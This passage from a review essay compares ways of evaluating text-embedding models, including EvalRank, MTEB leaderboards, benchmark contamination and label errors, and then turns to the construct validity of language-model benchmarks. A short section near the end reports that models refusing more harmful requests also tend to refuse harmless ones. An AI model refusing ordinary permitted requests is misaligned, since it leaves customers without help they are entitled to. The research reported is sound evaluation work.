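1. Take the 25% of pairs that people rated most similar in STS-B, and do the same for STR. In STS-B this is about 2,157 pairs, so the cut-off lies somewhere between 3 and 4 on the rating scale.
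2. Put every sentence from both datasets into a background set, which has 24,957 sentences.
3. For each sentence in a pair, rank all the other sentences by cosine and note the position of its partner. Each pair counts in both directions, which gives 6,989 rankings.
4. Average the results, either as the mean reciprocal rank or as Hits@*k*, the share of partners among the first *k* sentences.

The idea comes from a theory in cognitive psychology that the mind directly links only closely related concepts and connects others through intermediate ones, for example "engine" to "street" through "car". If the theory is right, a test only needs to check the close links.

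Suppose the background has six sentences: "How do I reset my password?", "I forgot my login details", "How do I reset my router?", "My parcel is late", "Where is my delivery?" and "The soup needs salt". The password and login sentences are a similar pair, and so are the parcel and delivery sentences. A model gives the password and router sentences a cosine of 0.85, password and login 0.80, parcel and delivery 0.75, and login and router 0.60. All other cosines are below 0.30.

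| Sentence | Closest sentence | Position of partner | 1/position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Router | 2 | 0.5 |
| Login | Password | 1 | 1 |
| Parcel | Delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery | Parcel | 1 | 1 |

The mean reciprocal rank is 3.5/4, or 0.875, and Hits@1 is 0.75. Without the router sentence in the background, the model would get a perfect score on both. The model could also get a perfect score under the STS rule. If people rated password and login 5, parcel and delivery 4, and parcel and soup 0, the cosines would have the same order as the ratings. STS would reveal the confusion with the router only if the dataset included that pair.

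The order of dissimilar sentences doesn't affect a model's EvalRank score as long as they rank below the sentence's partner. EvalRank also relies on a sentence having almost no good matches in the background besides its partner. This may not hold for the video captions in STS-B, where several people could have described the same clip.

Hits@1 predicted performance on the eight classification tasks better than STS-B did. Its correlations with performance were between 0.69 and 0.89 on seven of the tasks and 0.46 on the phrase task MPQA, while STS-B's ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. Mean reciprocal rank predicted performance almost as well as Hits@1.

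### The same sentences under a different rule

Wang and colleagues also ran EvalRank with pairs from only one dataset, for three of the tasks. This makes it possible to compare the two scoring rules on largely the same sentences:

| Source of pairs | Task | ρ, ordinary similarity score | ρ, EvalRank (Hits@1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | SciCite | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| STS-B | MR | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| STS-B | SST2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
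| STR | SciCite | −0.14 | 0.67 |
| STR | MR | −0.08 | 0.85 |
| STR | SST2 | −0.16 | 0.82 |

MR and SST2 both consist of film reviews, and switching to EvalRank added none to the benchmark. If unfamiliar texts had been the main problem, the correlations should have stayed low. STR even went from useless to slightly better than STS-B on all three tasks. The results for these tasks point to property mismatch.

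The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The paper doesn't say whether the background stayed the same when the pairs came from one dataset. If it always contained all 24,957 sentences, the STS-B rows also used STR sentences as wrong answers. This probably matters little. In a version of EvalRank for single words, adding 20,000 common words from Wikipedia to the background raised the correlation with MR from 0.84 to 0.88. That increase of 0.04 is much smaller than the gains in the table, which are all 0.32 or more.

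EvalRank also makes several changes at once. It drops the less similar pairs, adds thousands of comparisons that nobody rated, and ranks sentences separately for each query. The researchers didn't test these changes one by one, so it's unclear which helped most. EvalRank's rule also differs from the task's, since EvalRank trains no classifier.

The experiment by Reimers and colleagues with 16 measures is less confounded in this respect because only the measure changed. Low-similarity F1 still predicted task performance much better than Pearson correlation did.

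Their three tasks provide another clue. The table shows how well the 14 systems' order on one task matched their order on another:

| Tasks compared | ρ | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text reuse and related-or-not | 0.70 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Text reuse and article search | 0.82 | 0.51 to 0.94 |
| Related-or-not and article search | 0.91 | 0.73 to 0.97 |

The 0.91 is unsurprising, because both tasks use links between articles in the same German newspaper. Text reuse involves English answers about computer science, yet the systems' order on it largely carried over to German news. Their order by Pearson correlation, the official STS score, did not carry over to any of the tasks. The order on text reuse therefore predicted the order on German news better than the official STS score did, despite the change of language, genre and task.

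This doesn't rule out corpus mismatch. All three tasks compare whole answers or articles, while STS mostly compares single sentences, so a system that handles long texts well would have an advantage on all three but not on STS. But length can't explain why F1 did so much better than Pearson correlation on the same STS pairs.

### Weak points in the EvalRank evidence

EvalRank's high correlations may be largely due to the choice of models. Of the 67 models, 38 work by averaging word vectors and 29 are neural networks that process whole sentences. If EvalRank and a task both ranked every neural network above every word-averaging model, but their rankings were otherwise unrelated, the average ρ would still be 0.74, which is close to many of EvalRank's actual results.

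EvalRank does not fully separate word vectors from neural models. GloVe word vectors have a mean reciprocal rank of 61.0 (out of 100), while the neural model InferSent has 60.7. But plain BERT averages score 68.0, well above GloVe, whereas the two score about the same on STS-B. EvalRank's advantage could therefore come largely from correctly ranking BERT above word averages. That would still be a property mismatch, because the STS rule hides the difference, but it wouldn't show that EvalRank can be used to choose between two good neural models.

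The single-word version of EvalRank partly addresses this objection, because all 38 models tested are word vectors. EvalRank had a correlation of 0.88 with MR, compared with 0.44 to 0.75 for nine word-similarity datasets. But the vectors contain between 25 and 300 numbers each, and the classifiers in SentEval favour longer vectors. Part of the 0.88 correlation may therefore come from EvalRank ranking longer vectors above shorter ones.

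Whitening, which had inflated the STS scores of many models, does not explain the gap between STS-B and EvalRank. When Wang and colleagues excluded all post-processed models, EvalRank's correlation with MR was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for STS-B. MPQA was the only task on which any of the similarity datasets did better than EvalRank.

The choice of tasks is a larger limitation. The researchers who proposed EvalRank also chose the eight tasks for testing it, all of which involve classifying one text at a time. The single-word experiments included two more tasks, which compare sentences. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, no EvalRank measure had a correlation above 0.31. On SICK-E, which asks whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, EvalRank reached at most 0.63, while the word-similarity dataset MEN reached 0.71. The engineer's search box also compares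 texts, so EvalRank's results on film reviews may not carry over to it. All the models tested are also older than current embedding models.

### Evidence for the texts

Some results point to corpus mismatch instead. Abe and colleagues found that STS scores predicted passage retrieval better where the benchmark's vocabulary covered the texts well. The scoring rules stayed the same, so their experiment corresponds to changing only the texts in the two-by-two comparison.

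It is weaker evidence than the EvalRank result because the difference was uncertain. STS-B also already predicted retrieval well, so there was little mismatch to explain. In translation scoring, where there was more mismatch to explain, sentence length mattered but coverage made almost no difference overall.

The word-similarity datasets provide further evidence that the mismatch in texts is responsible. Their scores all come from correlating cosines with human ratings, yet the correlations of these scores with MR ranged from 0.44 to 0.75, with the highest for RW-Stanford, a dataset of rare words. The choice of words thus made a difference of up to 0.31 under the same scoring rule, although the datasets' annotators and instructions also differed.

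For the sentence datasets, the correlation with MR depends on which models are included. Across all 67 models, the yearly STS sets from 2012 to 2016 had correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. Across the 34 models without post-processing, the range was 0.38 to 0.64, and the 2016 set's correlation was clearly the highest. EvalRank's correlation for the same 34 models was higher still, at 0.86.

### Both kinds of change in one study

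*SentBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested eight versions of BERT and eight of RoBERTa, most of them trained further on sentences, in two ways on pairs from the same datasets. In one test, a trained classifier decides from two embeddings whether the sentences belong together. In the other, the model picks the better of two candidates for a given sentence using only cosine similarity.

Two of the datasets, DBpedia and Style Transfer, give very different results. The task in DBpedia is to judge whether two texts belong to the same category, and in Style Transfer it is to judge whether a modern English sentence and a Shakespearean one have the same content. For each dataset, the classifier test serves as the task, and the table shows how well the other tests predict the models' order on it. The correlations are calculated from the ranks in the paper.

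| Task (with classifier) | Base model | Same dataset, cosine | Other dataset, classifier | Other dataset, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | BERT | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| DBpedia | RoBERTa | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Style Transfer | BERT | −0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Style Transfer | RoBERTa | −0.24 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For DBpedia, changing the scoring rule hardly affected the order of the models. Changing the dataset affected it more, and changing both left almost no correlation. For Style Transfer, changing the rule alone made the correlation negative. Of the eight BERT models, the plain BERT average scored highest with a classifier (86.0%) and lowest by cosine (63.9%). Perhaps its cosines mostly reflect features such as style, which a classifier can learn to ignore.

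With eight models, a correlation is significant only if it is at least about 0.74 away from zero, so the negative values could be due to chance. The pattern is similar for BERT and RoBERTa, but the two groups used the same training methods, so they are not independent. Changing the dataset also changes both the texts and what counts as a match. Still, the results give good reason not to assume that the same kind of mismatch is responsible everywhere.

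### Newer predictors

There seems to be no published test of whether EvalRank also predicts the performance of newer models. *Sen2Pro* (2023), which proposes probabilistic sentence embeddings, uses EvalRank as one of its scores because EvalRank is meant to overcome the limits of earlier intrinsic evaluations. The paper provides no new evidence about how well EvalRank predicts performance.

Other researchers have looked for different predictors. In *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024) propose *information sufficiency*, which needs neither ratings nor labels. It measures how much one model's embedding $U$ of a text helps in predicting another model's embedding $V$ of the same text:

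$$I_S(U\to V)=\text{uncertainty about }V-\text{uncertainty about }V\text{ given }U$$

A model's score is the median of this quantity over all the other models. Suppose one model's embeddings record a text's subject and mood, and another's record only the subject. The first model's embeddings are enough to reconstruct the second's, but the reverse isn't true, so the first model scores higher. The score relies on the fact that if embeddings $V$ can be fully reconstructed from embeddings $U$, the best possible classifier using $U$ makes no more errors than the best one using $V$.

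Darrin and colleagues tested 34 models, including some based on large language models such as Mistral. The score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the models' average on MTEB. By type of task, the correlation was 0.89 for retrieval, 0.88 for classification, 0.85 for clustering, 0.83 for STS and 0.78 for reranking.

These figures come from models with MTEB averages from 40 to 68. Twelve of the models average above 62, and the next best averages 59. Among those twelve, the rank correlation is only about 0.2, based on the scores in the paper. Information sufficiency can separate good models from poor ones, but the engineer would learn little from it because they would only consider the good ones.

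The study also contains evidence for both mismatches. The score predicted performance on sentiment tasks, such as classifying film reviews, considerably better when the researchers computed it on Amazon product reviews instead of news articles, changing only the texts. They also found weaker correlations on STS, clustering and reranking, and suggest that an embedding can contain useful information in a form that direct comparisons such as cosine don't capture. Retrieval doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also compares embeddings directly but had the highest correlation.

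Another predictor is *neighbourhood retention*, the nearest-neighbour measure that Myntti and colleagues tested on 25 current models. It compares the ten nearest neighbours of each text in a pair. Its correlation with task scores, without added instructions to the models, varied greatly:

| Task | ρ with neighbourhood retention |
|---|---|
| Matching translations (Tatoeba, 10 languages) | 0.89 to 0.97 |
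| Finding answers to science questions (ARCChallenge) | 0.89 |
| Finding answers to web questions (WebFAQ, 12 languages other than English) | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| Finding answers to web questions (WebFAQ, English) | 0.62 |
| Judging summaries (SummEval) | 0.64 |
| Judging whether one text follows from another (RTE3, 4 languages) | −0.23 to 0.39 |

The lower result for English web questions may be the most relevant one for an English help site. Some of the 25 models handle only English, so they do badly in other languages and are easy to separate from the multilingual models. This probably raises the correlations in those languages.

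Neighbourhood retention uses the task's own texts, which largely removes corpus mismatch, so its failure on RTE3 probably comes from a property mismatch. The researchers used only pairs of contradictory texts, and MTEB gives models higher scores for placing such pairs far apart, so there's little reason to expect a good model to give them the same neighbours. With only 90 pairs per language, noise may also have lowered the correlations. The method needs paired texts, so Myntti and colleagues couldn't apply it to ordinary classification, and their results don't show whether EvalRank's success on those tasks would hold for current models.

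## Reading suites and leaderboards that average many tasks

No single intrinsic measure predicts every task, so researchers now commonly run each model on many tasks and publish all the scores. The engineer can then look up the score on the task closest to what the search box does, instead of guessing search quality from a similarity score. Leaderboards also combine the scores into one figure, which is easier to read but hides most of this information.

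### The task types in MTEB

Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, introduced the best-known suite of this kind. Developers of models such as Sentence-BERT had tested them only on STS and classification, which left open whether the models would work for search or for grouping texts. The original suite has 58 datasets in 112 languages, divided into eight types:

| Type | What the model has to do | Main measure | Datasets in the English average |
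|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Find the relevant documents in a collection | nDCG@10 | 15 |
| Classification | Supply embeddings to a simple classifier | Accuracy | 12 |
| Clustering | Group texts, for example by topic | V-measure | 11 |
| STS | Follow human similarity ratings | Spearman's ρ | 10 |
| Reranking | Order a short list of texts by relevance to a query | Mean average precision | 4 |
| Pair classification | Recognise duplicates or paraphrases | Average precision | 3 |
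| Summarisation | Follow human ratings of machine-written summaries | Spearman's ρ | 1 |
| Bitext mining | Match sentences with their translations | F1 | 0 |

V-measure is highest when the model's groups match the dataset's labels. Average precision is highest when all the correct items rank above all the incorrect ones.

The overall English score is the plain average over 56 datasets, so task types with more datasets count for more. Retrieval makes up 27% of the average and summarisation less than 2%. A task type also has more influence if its scores vary more between models. Among the 31 models in the paper's main results, retrieval scores range from 8 to 50, but summarisation scores only from 23 to 32. Going from the worst retrieval score to the best adds about 11 points to a model's average, while going from the worst summarisation score to the best adds 0.15.

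In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the suite to more than 500 datasets in over 250 languages and built several leaderboards from them. To avoid datasets that merely repeat each other's results, they predicted models' scores on each dataset from the same models' scores on the others, then dropped the most predictable dataset. They repeated this until the correlation between predicted and actual scores was below 0.8 for every remaining dataset, except for some they kept to preserve the range of languages and task types.

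The resulting multilingual leaderboard has 132 datasets, including 43 for classification and only 18 for ordinary retrieval. A good average on it is therefore weaker evidence of good search than one on the 2022 English suite. The overall leader in the paper, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scores 57.1 in retrieval, behind GritLM-7B's 58.3.

### Similarity models and search models

In 2022, models built for similarity did badly at retrieval, and models built for retrieval did less well on semantic textual similarity (STS). Two pairs of models show this clearly because the models in each pair differ mainly in their last stage of training. In that stage, one model learned from sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies the other, and the second model learned from web search queries with matching passages.

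| Model | Last stage of training | STS | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST5-XXL | Sentence pairs | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| GTR-XXL | Search queries | 78.4 | 48.5 |
| SGPT-5.8B-nli | Sentence pairs | 80.5 | 32.3 |
| SGPT-5.8B-msmarco | Search queries | 78.1 | 50.3 |

Training for search lowers these models' STS scores by 2 to 4 points, while training for similarity lowers their retrieval scores by 6 to 18 points. The contrast is sharper for the version of SimCSE trained on labelled sentence pairs, which beats averaged GloVe word vectors by 17 points on STS but by only 0.2 in retrieval.

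Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the split to the kinds of text each task compares. STS compares two texts of the same kind, whereas retrieval matches a short query to a long document. The results on QuoraRetrieval support this explanation. This retrieval dataset mostly matches questions with other questions, and SGPT-5.8B-nli beats the version trained for search on it.

Across all 31 models, STS and retrieval scores have a rank correlation of 0.41, with an approximate interval of 0.06 to 0.67. These models include some very weak ones, such as plain BERT. Among the 16 with an overall average above 55, the correlation is −0.50. Abe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 for passage retrieval, probably because their models also varied widely in quality.

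Part of that reversal comes from the selection, since a model that is weak on STS needs strong results elsewhere to reach an average of 55. Also, 12 of the 16 models belong to three families, so they provide less independent evidence than 16 unrelated models would. But an engineer choosing from the top of the list was choosing among these same models, and among them a high STS score was, if anything, a bad sign for search.

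### Correlations among newer models

Many newer models train on a mixture of search, similarity and classification data, so the split may have narrowed. There seem to be no published correlations between task types for the models of 2025 and 2026. The nearest substitute comes from El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, who scored 13 models on small samples from MTEB datasets. Most of the models are older than 2025, but they include Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Google's embeddinggemma-300m, both from that year. The English scores give these rank correlations:

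| | Classification | Clustering | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Reranking | 0.83 | 0.73 | |
| Clustering | 0.68 | | |

All six correlations are positive, and reranking, which El Assadi and colleagues use as a stand-in for retrieval, correlates fairly well with STS. But with only 13 models, the interval for 0.71 runs from 0.26 to 0.91, and the one for 0.42 includes zero. Reranking is also easier than searching a whole collection, and 12 of the 13 models score between 93 and 97 on it. The figures suggest that task types agree better now than in 2022, but they don't establish this.

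### How the winner depends on the average

When models are good at different things, the choice of datasets and formula can decide which one comes first. In this made-up example, a suite has two search datasets, one classification dataset and one STS dataset:

| Model | Search 1 | Search 2 | Classification | STS | Average of datasets | Average of types | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
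| A | 62 | 58 | 70 | 76 | **66.5** | 68.7 | 4 |
| B | 51 | 49 | 72 | 87 | 64.8 | 69.7 | **5** |
| C | 49 | 47 | 80 | 86 | 65.5 | **71.3** | 3 |

Model A has the best plain average because search, with two datasets, counts twice. If we first average the scores on those two datasets, so that each task type counts once, Model C comes out ahead. It also does if we remove the second search dataset and take a plain average.

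The last column uses the *Borda count*, a voting method in which a model gets one point on each dataset for every other model it beats. Model B wins with 5 points, despite having the lowest plain average, because the method ignores the size of the gaps. B's one-point lead over C on STS counts as much as A's 11-point lead over B on the first search dataset. The result also depends on which other models are included. Without C, A and B would tie because each beats the other on two datasets.

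None of the three totals is needed for the help pages. A is about ten points ahead on both search datasets, and its poor results in the other columns don't matter.

Real leaderboards contain such reversals. On the 2022 English suite, SGPT-5.8B-msmarco has a higher plain average than ST5-XL (58.8 to 57.9), but a lower one if each task type counts equally (57.2 to 58.0). The multilingual leaderboard ranks models by Borda count and also lists their averages. In the paper, multilingual-mpnet-base ranks sixth with an average of 52.0, one place above multilingual-e5-small with 55.5. Multilingual-mpnet-base has the best pair classification score of all twelve models, but its retrieval score is at least 14 points below those of the top four. Losing a task by a large margin lowers a model's average a lot, but the number of Borda points it can lose on that task is limited.

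### Fifteen ways to rank the same models

Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, tested how much such choices matter on the real leaderboard. They took the multilingual scores published by 26 December 2025 and kept only open models whose developers reported not training them on the datasets for the task in question. They ranked these models separately for each of nine task types, covering English, French, German, Hindi and Spanish in detail.

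The 15 ranking schemes combine five ways of combining scores with three ways of weighting datasets. One of the five is the ordinary weighted average. Another measures how close a model comes to an imaginary model with the best score on every dataset, and how far it is from one with the worst score on every dataset. A third balances overall performance against a model's worst shortfall, and the last two compare models pair by pair. One weighting treats all datasets equally, another favors datasets whose removal changes the results most, and the third favors datasets that separate the models well and give different results from the other datasets.

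The researchers also varied the datasets. They grouped those whose scores had a correlation above 0.9, then made three subsets by drawing one dataset at random from each group. French clustering, for example, has four datasets, three of which rank the models almost identically. Those three make up 75% of the score in a plain average, but half in each subset, which includes only one of them.

Only a few models consistently ranked near the top. In English, llama-embed-nemotron-8b and Qwen3-Embedding-4B reached the top ten in eight of the nine task types under most schemes, but in only five under the schemes that favour datasets whose removal matters most. Only llama-embed-nemotron-8b was among the most consistent models in all five languages. In Hindi and Spanish, it reached the top ten in five or six of the seven task types with data.

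A place in the top ten is a modest requirement, and the leaders varied. Qwen3-Embedding-8B came first in classification in all five languages, Octen-Embedding-8B did best in English reranking, and the much smaller bilingual-embedding-large did best in English retrieval. The retrieval result partly reflects the filter, which removes models trained on any of the retrieval datasets, so the engineer shouldn't conclude that bilingual-embedding-large would beat every current model on the help pages.

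Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between each of their rankings and the official one. The ranges cover the 15 schemes:

| Task type | English | The other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.98 |
| Retrieval | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
| STS | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Clustering | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| Pair classification | 0.65 to 0.77 | 0.70 to 0.95 |

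Agreement was highest for bitext mining, at 0.85 to 0.98 across all five languages. The paper's main text reports 0.93 to 0.97 for classification, but this range holds only for French, German and Spanish.

The ranking schemes can't fully explain the low English figures. English has only one dataset for multilabel classification, where a text can have several labels, so all 15 schemes give the same order. That order's correlation with the official ranking is just 0.57, so the official ranking must also be based on other scores. The same may be true for the other English tasks.

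The tests of dataset choice are also incomplete. The researchers report stable leaders under both kinds of change for 14 of the 45 combinations of language and task type. Most of the others had too few datasets to form different subsets. All ten English classification datasets, for instance, differed enough to stay in separate groups, so every subset contained all ten.

### Training on the benchmark

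A suite's datasets are public, and many include a training portion. Developers can legitimately train on it, but their model then has an advantage on that dataset that it won't have on a company's help pages. The developer has created this corpus mismatch by fitting the model to the benchmark.

In 2022, Muennighoff and colleagues noticed that some small models did far better than bigger ones on a dataset of scientific papers, probably because the small models had trained on parts of it. They ignored this overlap when scoring because they thought it would hardly matter in an average over enough datasets. That assumption was no longer safe by 2025, when *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) plotted average scores against training overlap on the original English suite and concluded that the highest-ranking models got their scores by training on benchmark tasks.

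The leaderboard now shows a *zero-shot score* for each model whose developers disclose their training data:

$$z = 1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of datasets in the benchmark and $n_{\text{train}}$ is the number the model trained on. For example, e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95% on the second English version, which has 41 datasets, so it trained on about two of them.

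The score is too coarse for the engineer to tell whether those two datasets are the relevant ones, or whether the model trained on similar texts from elsewhere. It also depends on developers honestly disclosing their training data. The leaderboard at first hid every model with a score below 100% but still showed those with unknown training data. Users complained that this punished developers for being open, and Chung and colleagues replaced the filter with a more gradual one.

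Enevoldsen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by leaving two popular training sources, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, out of the second English version. Its ranking correlates with the original's at 0.90. Three small English models did notably worse on the new version, probably because they had trained on those two datasets.

*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can score higher on familiar tasks yet do worse on new ones. The researchers trained models on different shares of a large collection that includes training data for many MTEB tasks. Models trained on the whole collection did well on those tasks, but on unfamiliar ones they sometimes did worse than models trained on a fifth of it.

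Private test data offers stronger protection. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (October 2025) announced a trial version of the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, which combines open and private datasets. According to InfoQ (2025), it targets the "generalization gap" between good results on public benchmarks and worse ones in production. The datasets cover fields such as law, healthcare, finance and code in 20 languages. Briefly's *Hugging Face Introduces RTEB, a New Benchmark for Evaluating Retrieval Models* reports that only the maintainers can access the private datasets, and that they publish only samples and descriptive statistics.

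If a model ranks much lower on the private datasets than on the open ones, training overlap is a likely reason, but a lower score alone isn't evidence of overlap. Private datasets also have drawbacks. The blogger stephantul points out in *Evaluating static models on RTEB* that developers have to hand over their model for testing, and that keeping the leaderboard up to date takes the maintainers a lot of work. Outsiders also can't check the private labels for mistakes.

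### Faulty labels

El Assadi and colleagues tested people and 13 embedding models on the same tasks, using samples from 16 MTEB datasets in five languages. People averaged 77.6%, which placed them fourth overall, and the best model averaged 80.1%. Taken at face value, these averages would make the best model slightly better than people at judging what texts mean.

Some of the datasets make this hard to believe. In one, the task is to identify the emotion in a short message. People matched the official label only 45.8% of the time and often disagreed with each other. For example, a message from someone who feels like "a noob" when customers make dull jokes could express sadness, anger or surprise. In another dataset, the task is to group scientific papers by subject, although many papers belong to several. Two annotators' groupings agreed no better than chance. People scored 49.2 on this task,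 and the best model scored 84.6. The Russian part of a third dataset, STS22, contained text damaged in processing.

A model can learn which label a dataset tends to use for an ambiguous message, especially if it has trained on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues used a training collection that includes data for all three of these tasks. Training overlap and faulty labels can therefore reinforce each other, because a model scores higher by learning the labellers' habits, which don't help anyone else who uses it.

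El Assadi and colleagues argue that models seem to outperform people most on tasks where people agree least with each other. Their reranking results don't fit this well. People agreed strongly about relevance in those tasks, yet in English they scored 87.2 while the best model scored 96.4. The human scores are also rough, because each dataset had only 20 to 50 items and the annotators were among the paper's authors, with only one for each language other than English. The study is more convincing as a way to find bad datasets than as a comparison of people and models.

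### Choosing from the columns

Despite these problems, a suite is still much more useful than a single similarity benchmark, provided that the user checks the scores for each type of task as well as the average. In the 2022 results, ST5-XXL had the best average and the best STS score, but the retrieval column showed it in eleventh place, eight points behind the leader.

The engineer should therefore start with the task type, using the retrieval column for a search box and the classification column for a tool that sorts incoming complaints. But the names of the types can be misleading. If the help pages are a list of frequently asked questions and the software matches customers' questions to them, the task is more like QuoraRetrieval than like finding a passage in an encyclopedia.

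The retrieval column is itself an average, so the engineer should next look within it for datasets from a similar domain. MTEB includes CQADupStack, which uses questions from Stack Exchange forums, some of them about software. For law, chemistry or finance, single-domain suites such as FinMTEB have more similar texts. Few datasets will be relevant, so it is practical to check whether a model trained on them and to read a few dozen items for wrong labels.

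Finally, a gap between two models' scores is only informative if it is larger than the noise. Enevoldsen and colleagues limit their reduced retrieval datasets to 1,000 queries. If nDCG@10 varies from query to query with a standard deviation of 35 points, which is plausible, a model's average over 1,000 queries has a standard error of 1.1 points. Both models answer the same queries, so some of the sampling error cancels when their scores are compared. If their results on individual queries correlate at 0.7, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points, and a lead of less than about 1.7 points could easily be chance.

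The engineer can also count how many datasets each model wins. Two equally good models would split 15 datasets 12 to 3, or more unevenly, about 4% of the time. The true figure is somewhat higher because some datasets share the same documents. If neither check separates the leading models, price and speed are better reasons to choose between them than leaderboard rank.

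## How far the lessons carry to language-model benchmarks

Suppose the company also wants a chatbot that reads the help pages and writes answers for customers. The engineer must then choose a language model, and language-model leaderboards rely heavily on exam-style questions. Both kinds of mismatch are easy to find in these leaderboards, but it is less clear that they change how models rank, as they did for STS and sentence embeddings, because language models that do well on one test usually do well on others.

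### Exam questions and customers' messages

An exam question contains the information needed to answer it, whereas a customer may write "it's doing it again" without naming the product. Exam questions can also be unusual in less obvious ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so AIME scores don't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. This is a corpus mismatch, and as with embeddings, it changes the ranking only if performance drops more for some models than for others.

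Property mismatch arises because most exam scores are counts of answers that match a key. A support chatbot also has to ask for missing details, admit when the help pages contain no answer, and do this reliably for thousands of customers.

Scoring answers by whether they match a key can reward the wrong behaviour. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on bAbI, a set of simple reading puzzles, and told them to respond with a single word. But 52 of the 1,000 questions ask for a two-step route, and the answers in the key are two words long, such as "west north". A model could get these questions right only by disobeying the instruction. Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong, and the other six got at least one right.

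### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test qualities such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Three forms of it are useful for judging benchmarks:

- *Convergent validity* means that tests of the same quality agree. Two tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models in a similar order.
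- *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different qualities agree less. If a test of mathematical reasoning ranks models exactly as a test of historical knowledge does, at least one of them probably measures something else.
- *Predictive validity* means that scores predict performance elsewhere. Models with higher mathematics scores should make fewer mistakes in a company's accounts. Predictiveness, the agreement between two orders of models, is one way to measure this.

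A benchmark can have one form of validity without the others. A "reasoning" test that mostly measures careful reading has poor construct validity, but it might predict very well which model will answer customers correctly. The engineer mainly needs predictive validity. When nobody has measured it for the task, the other two forms help the engineer judge whether a benchmark measures what its name says.

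Bean and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers deal with validity. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper:

| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the quality it measures | 78.2% |
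| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| The paper compares models using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The score relies at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |

The 53.4% is based on a lenient standard, since it includes papers that merely argue that their tasks resemble real work. The percentages are also approximate, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review shows that evidence of validity is often missing, but a benchmark without that evidence could still rank models correctly for a task.

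### Whether tests of the same quality agree

Desai and colleagues tested convergent and discriminant validity directly. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The models whose size is public range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 test safety, including whether a model refuses harmful requests, shows bias or leaks private information. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the quality each is supposed to measure.

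They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median one, and four more, including bAbI, whose results depended too much on the answer format. For every pair of the remaining 48, they computed Spearman's ρ between the two benchmarks' rankings of the models. If the groups are meaningful, ρ should be higher within a group than between groups.

Reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, and only summarisation benchmarks gave distinct results. Capability tests therefore have good convergent validity (tests of the same capability give similar results) but poor discriminant validity (tests of different capabilities do too). Many safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two tests of bias, or two tests of refusal, often ranked the models quite differently, and some correlations were negative. This may be because "bias"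 covers several distinct qualities, in which case two sound tests could give different results.

The researchers also hid a fifth of the models' answers to individual questions and predicted whether each was right, using either one ability score per model for both benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured accuracy by how often the predictions ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Separate scores raised this by only 0.011 for pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but by 0.062 for pairs that test refusal of harmful requests and needless refusal of harmless ones. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a company that chooses a chatbot only by its score for refusing harmful requests might get one that refuses ordinary customers' harmless requests.

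Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring. One question in BBQ, a well-known test of bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23).

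The way a benchmark is scored also affects which others it agrees with. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by another language model. In a regression on the correlations between benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for measuring the same quality. Format and quality are hard to separate because the benchmarks graded by a language model appear to be mostly refusal tests. The clearest example of format's effect is a multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

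This resembles the EvalRank result, where changing the scoring rule on largely the same sentences changed which embedding models ranked highest. A multiple-choice test about software may predict the chatbot's performance less well than its subject suggests, because the chatbot will write free-form answers.

### The case for a general factor

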